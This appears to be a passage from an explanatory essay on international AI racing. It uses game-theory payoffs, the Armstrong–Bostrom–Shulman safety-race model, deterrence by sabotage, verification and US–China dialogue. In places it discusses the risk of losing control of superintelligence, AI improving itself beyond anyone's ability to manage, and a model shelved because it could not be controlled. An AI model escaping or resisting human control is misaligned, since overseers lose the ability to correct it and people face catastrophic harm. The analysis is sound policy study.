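When the danger is low, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −2.5, though both would have preferred 0. Jervis notes that states can cooperate in such a game if they expect to play it many times, because each can punish the other later for cheating. But if the winner of a race gained a permanent advantage, there would be no second round in which to punish cheating.

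With p = 0.2 and q = 0.25, the game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag but should leave if he expects another to leave. Likewise, each state here wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. If r is the chance that the rival races, holding back gives −28r and racing gives −12 − 13r, so holding back is better unless a state is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will race.

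If q rises to 0.3, joining a race adds so much danger that a state should hold back even when its rival is racing. The state would rather lose to its rival than race and make it more likely that both are destroyed.

Racing alone is worthwhile only if 10 − 110p is positive, so p must be below 1/11, or about 0.09. This is the earlier rule for accepting an unreliable system, V ÷ (V + L), with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100. The incentive to race depends heavily on the amplification claim. If technological superiority brings only half the expected political benefit, so that winning is worth 5 and the rival loses 5, the threshold falls to about 0.05. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.25, a state facing a racing rival then gets −25 if it races and −24 if it holds back. Holding back is now best whatever the rival does, so the game is no longer a trust dilemma.

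The two states may also disagree about the danger, in which case the less worried one can decide whether both race. Suppose one believes that p is 0.02 and the other believes it is 0.2. The first will race. By its own estimates, the second then gets −25 if it races and −28 if it doesn't, so it races too, although it thinks the race is a terrible mistake.

Real governments have more choices than the players in this game. They can race slowly, help a rival, or buy AI from companies that race whether or not the state wants them to. Losing to a democracy may also be much less bad than losing to a dictatorship. The game is still useful for identifying what people disagree about, because someone who favours racing must think the danger is low, the prize is large or the rival will race anyway.

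### Why more information can raise the danger

The danger is fixed in the game, but a developer can reduce it by working more carefully. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how much care racing teams would take. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

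More teams make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 2, no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and every team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Two teams would both choose complete safety, but five would each choose a safety level of only 0.4 out of 1, which makes the chance of disaster 60 per cent. This is because a team's caution reduces the risk of disaster only if that team wins, and a team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

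Information can have a similar effect. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing about their skill. If each learns its own skill, the average chance is 33 per cent, and if both also learn the other's, it is 42 per cent. A team that knows nothing gains little from a small cut in safety, because it probably won't change who wins. But if a team knows its rival is just ahead, it can see that a small cut would be enough to win. The leader knows this too, so it can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. If it leads by 0.1, it chooses a safety of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

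The risk also depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. If each team thinks losing to the other is only half as bad as a disaster, the average chance of disaster with full information falls from 42 to 23 per cent. A state can therefore make the race safer for itself by persuading its rival that losing would be tolerable.

These results do not mean that secrecy is best in practice, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements and they learn one another's skill but not how careful the others are being. If they could also check each other's safety work, each could promise to be careful as long as the others were. AI companies now publish test scores that show roughly who is ahead, but outsiders have little means of checking how much safety work the companies do.

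### The case for racing

Most people who favour racing accept that it is dangerous but think that losing would be worse. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and deny adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. Their lead would give them military superiority, and they would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined them. Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually prefer accepting this offer to competing.

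Aschenbrenner's plan to spend a lead on safety depends on how long the lead is. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months to solve a safety problem and still be in front, but one that is a month ahead cannot. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader takes more care when its lead is large, which supports part of this argument. But a large lead is hard to get, and in 2026 the best downloadable models were only a few months behind the best private ones on most measures.

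Ferguson bases his case on weapons that already exist. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to increase production to 300,000 drones by 2027. Ukraine expected to make 10 million in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers between 8 and 15 million. He thinks remaining a superpower will take investment comparable to what the United States and the Soviet Union spent on nuclear weapons. A pause would work only if everyone observed it, and he considers reliable verification nearly impossible because states can hide or falsify software and training data. He also doubts that Washington or Beijing would accept limits on the most advanced AI while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies were pursuing it.

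This argument is strong for drones. Ukraine could not have defended itself by declining to build them, and an army can stop using a drone that does not work. The danger of losing control is small, so the drone race is at worst a prisoner's dilemma for both sides, and a state that holds back alone may lose a war. It does not follow that states should race to superintelligence, where the danger of losing control could be far higher than the 9 per cent at which racing alone stops being worthwhile in the game. Ferguson moves from drones to superintelligence in a few paragraphs, but his reasons for racing apply to superintelligence much less well than his doubts about verification do.

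There is also an economic argument that does not depend on weapons. Paul Scharre rejects the phrase "AI arms race" but thinks countries may be racing to adopt AI across their industries. He points out in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that from 1830 to 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. By 1900 Europe made 62 per cent of the world's manufactured goods, and used that strength to conquer much of the world. But those countries gained by spreading new technology through their economies over decades, which a state could do without trying to be first to superintelligence.

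### The case against racing to superintelligence

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in any country's own interest. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most mental work as well as skilled people. They think supporters of racing underestimate the danger and exaggerate the prize, because they doubt the winner could completely dominate the losers. International cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the same benefits at much less risk. In the game's terms, they think p is higher than racers believe and winning is worth less than 10.

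The two later wrote the 2026 paper on the risks of an AI race with Matthew Rendall, so the papers are not independent opinions. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that starts a race may lose it, start a war or lose control of the technology. Racing makes losing control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about predicting war than some other critics of racing. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, as states have done before. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry about Taiwan, which China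 claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

They think Aschenbrenner assumes too much about how the leader and its rival would behave. China would have to wait while the United States pulled ahead, and Washington would then have to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. In September 2026 Trump expressed the amplification claim himself when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

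Other developers could also undermine a careful leader. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of them dismissed safety concerns. Even well-meaning developers can misjudge a system. If ten projects each have a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one will is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This is a good argument against relying on every developer's judgment, but a weaker one against a lead for one country, because its government could use the lead to restrain the other projects.

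It is also uncertain whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues say it does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and spread almost all of the story of such a race. Many of them work in the technology industry, which benefits from less regulation and more public money. The United States has also let Nvidia sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

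Public statements are limited evidence, since a government secretly racing would have good reason to deny it. Chinese companies are certainly competing hard to build better models, whatever their government intends. But in a trust dilemma, a false belief about the rival can be enough to start a race. If American leaders are 90 per cent sure that China is racing when it is not, they will race, and China will then have a reason to race too.

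### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre thinks the phrase "arms race" misdescribes the competition between armed forces. Like Horowitz, he sees AI as a general technology rather than a weapon that states stockpile. Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI took up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He prefers "adoption competition", because the advantage goes to whoever works out how to use the technology best. This fits Horowitz's theory about what adopting a technology requires, and the history of the Shadow drone. The Pentagon has since asked for much more money for drones, but most of a drone's price goes on things other than AI.

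The name affects what governments do. A government that thinks it is in an adoption competition has reason to spend on training and testing, while one that thinks it is in a race may skip them. Scharre fears that armed forces could then field unsafe systems. He also expects a dangerous competition over speed. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made faster but worse decisions. An army that keeps people in charge might then lose to one that does not, so both would remove them.

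Trading programs that react within milliseconds have caused sudden stock market crashes, and exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Two armies with autonomous weapons might similarly start or escalate a war before anyone could intervene, but no authority like an exchange could halt it. Scharre thinks a change on this scale would take decades, except perhaps in cyber operations, where militaries can use AI without waiting for hardware.

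Smaller wars could speed up the competition. Kempkey and colleagues note that researchers counted 61 armed conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. They expect such wars to accelerate military AI by showing what it can do and spreading the methods. They also suggest, more speculatively, that armies under pressure may deploy systems before making them safe. The war with Iran could accelerate military AI even though it brought the United States so little, because other states can more easily see how many targets Maven helped to find than judge what it contributed to the outcome.

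### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose to prevent such a race with the threat of sabotage. They expect that any great power would rather sabotage a rival's project than let the rival reach superintelligence alone. It could hack into the project and spoil the training of a new model or, if that failed, attack the data centres. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to seek superintelligence alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

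The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if it makes the expected payoff from racing negative. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races alone expects to gain 7.8. If sabotage stops four projects out of five but causes no other loss, racing is still worth 1.56 (0.2 × 7.8), so the threat does not deter the state. If the state also loses 2 in wasted money and equipment on each failed project, the expected payoff is −0.04 (0.2 × 7.8 − 0.8 × 2), which is just low enough to deter it.

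The proposal is meant to prevent one catastrophe, but it is dangerous because it could give states a reason to risk a different one, war. With the same numbers as before, the rival expects a payoff of −11.8 without sabotage and about −2.4 with sabotage that works four times out of five. If war has a payoff of −100 for the rival, the rival should accept a chance of war of up to 9 per cent to carry out the sabotage.

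Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly which training run would lead to superintelligence. A state might notice its rival's project too late, or attack a harmless one by mistake. Hacking might delay a project by only a few weeks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

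These objections show that sabotage would be an unreliable deterrent, but it might still have some effect. A government can fear sabotage without being certain it will happen, and states already spy on and hack one another. The proposal is weakest when a project is moving so fast that its rivals have only weeks to detect it and agree on a response, which is also when the proposal matters most.

### Agreements, verification and the calls to slow down

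| View | Agreements | Verification | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Aschenbrenner in 2024 | Rivals accept terms once democracies are ahead | More important later, when the terms apply | Fast at first, with a lead that allows time for safety |
| Ferguson | Narrow ones, such as preventing accidental war | Nearly impossible for broad limits | No pause |
| Scharre | Rules for particular dangers, since a general ban is unrealistic | Difficult, because software is hard to measure | Time for testing before deployment |
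| Rendall and colleagues | Shared safety research first | A major obstacle to a ban, less so for research | No race to superintelligence |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A threat does much of the work of a treaty | States watch each other's projects | No rush to superintelligence by one state |

Imperfect verification can still be useful. Suppose two states in the prisoner's dilemma agree to hold back, and one of them cheats. If the other state finds out in time, it races too, and the cheat gets −2.5 instead of 7.8. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 76 per cent (7.8 ÷ 10.3). In the trust dilemma, inspectors would only have to reassure each side that the other was holding back, because a state that races alone gets −12 and so has no reason to cheat.

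Ferguson is probably right that nobody could verify a ban on software for small drones. But the largest training runs need big data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so other states have some chance of finding them. Inspections could still expose military secrets, as Ferguson warns. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods will probably eventually make it possible to develop superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A limit on large training runs might therefore give safety researchers some more years without being a permanent solution.

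Amodei now puts more weight on slowing down. Ferguson reports that in June 2026 Anthropic expressed concern that its models might soon improve themselves beyond anyone's ability to manage, and he describes the company as advocating a pause. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for others. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

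This position is compatible with the entente, since a coalition that was ahead could choose to slow down, but it relies much more on the leader's own restraint. Outside evaluators also help with the problem in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, because they can tell rivals something about a company's safety as well as its skill. Coordinating the pace is harder, since a company that slows down loses customers if others do not. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer may delay a product it cannot control, which is easier than delaying one that seems to work.

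Trump rejected new limits on AI. Axios reported that he called a strong and smart president the only guardrail the technology needs. Without government support, companies can coordinate only voluntarily, and their agreements would not bind Chinese developers.

The two governments have started to talk, however. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. Nothing they announced limits what either country may build, but an incident channel could keep one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Even Ferguson thinks this kind of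 narrow cooperation is possible.

Rendall and colleagues go further and suggest that the two countries share research on keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about safety.

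Safer technology could also make racing more tempting. Suppose shared research reduced p from 0.2 to 0.02 and q from 0.25 to 0.025. The trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and two states that had been holding back would now race and get −2.5 each instead of 0. But if they would have raced anyway, the research would improve their result from −25 each to −2.5. Assuming they would otherwise either both race or both hold back, on these numbers they gain on average from sharing the research if the chance that they would have raced without it was more than one in ten.
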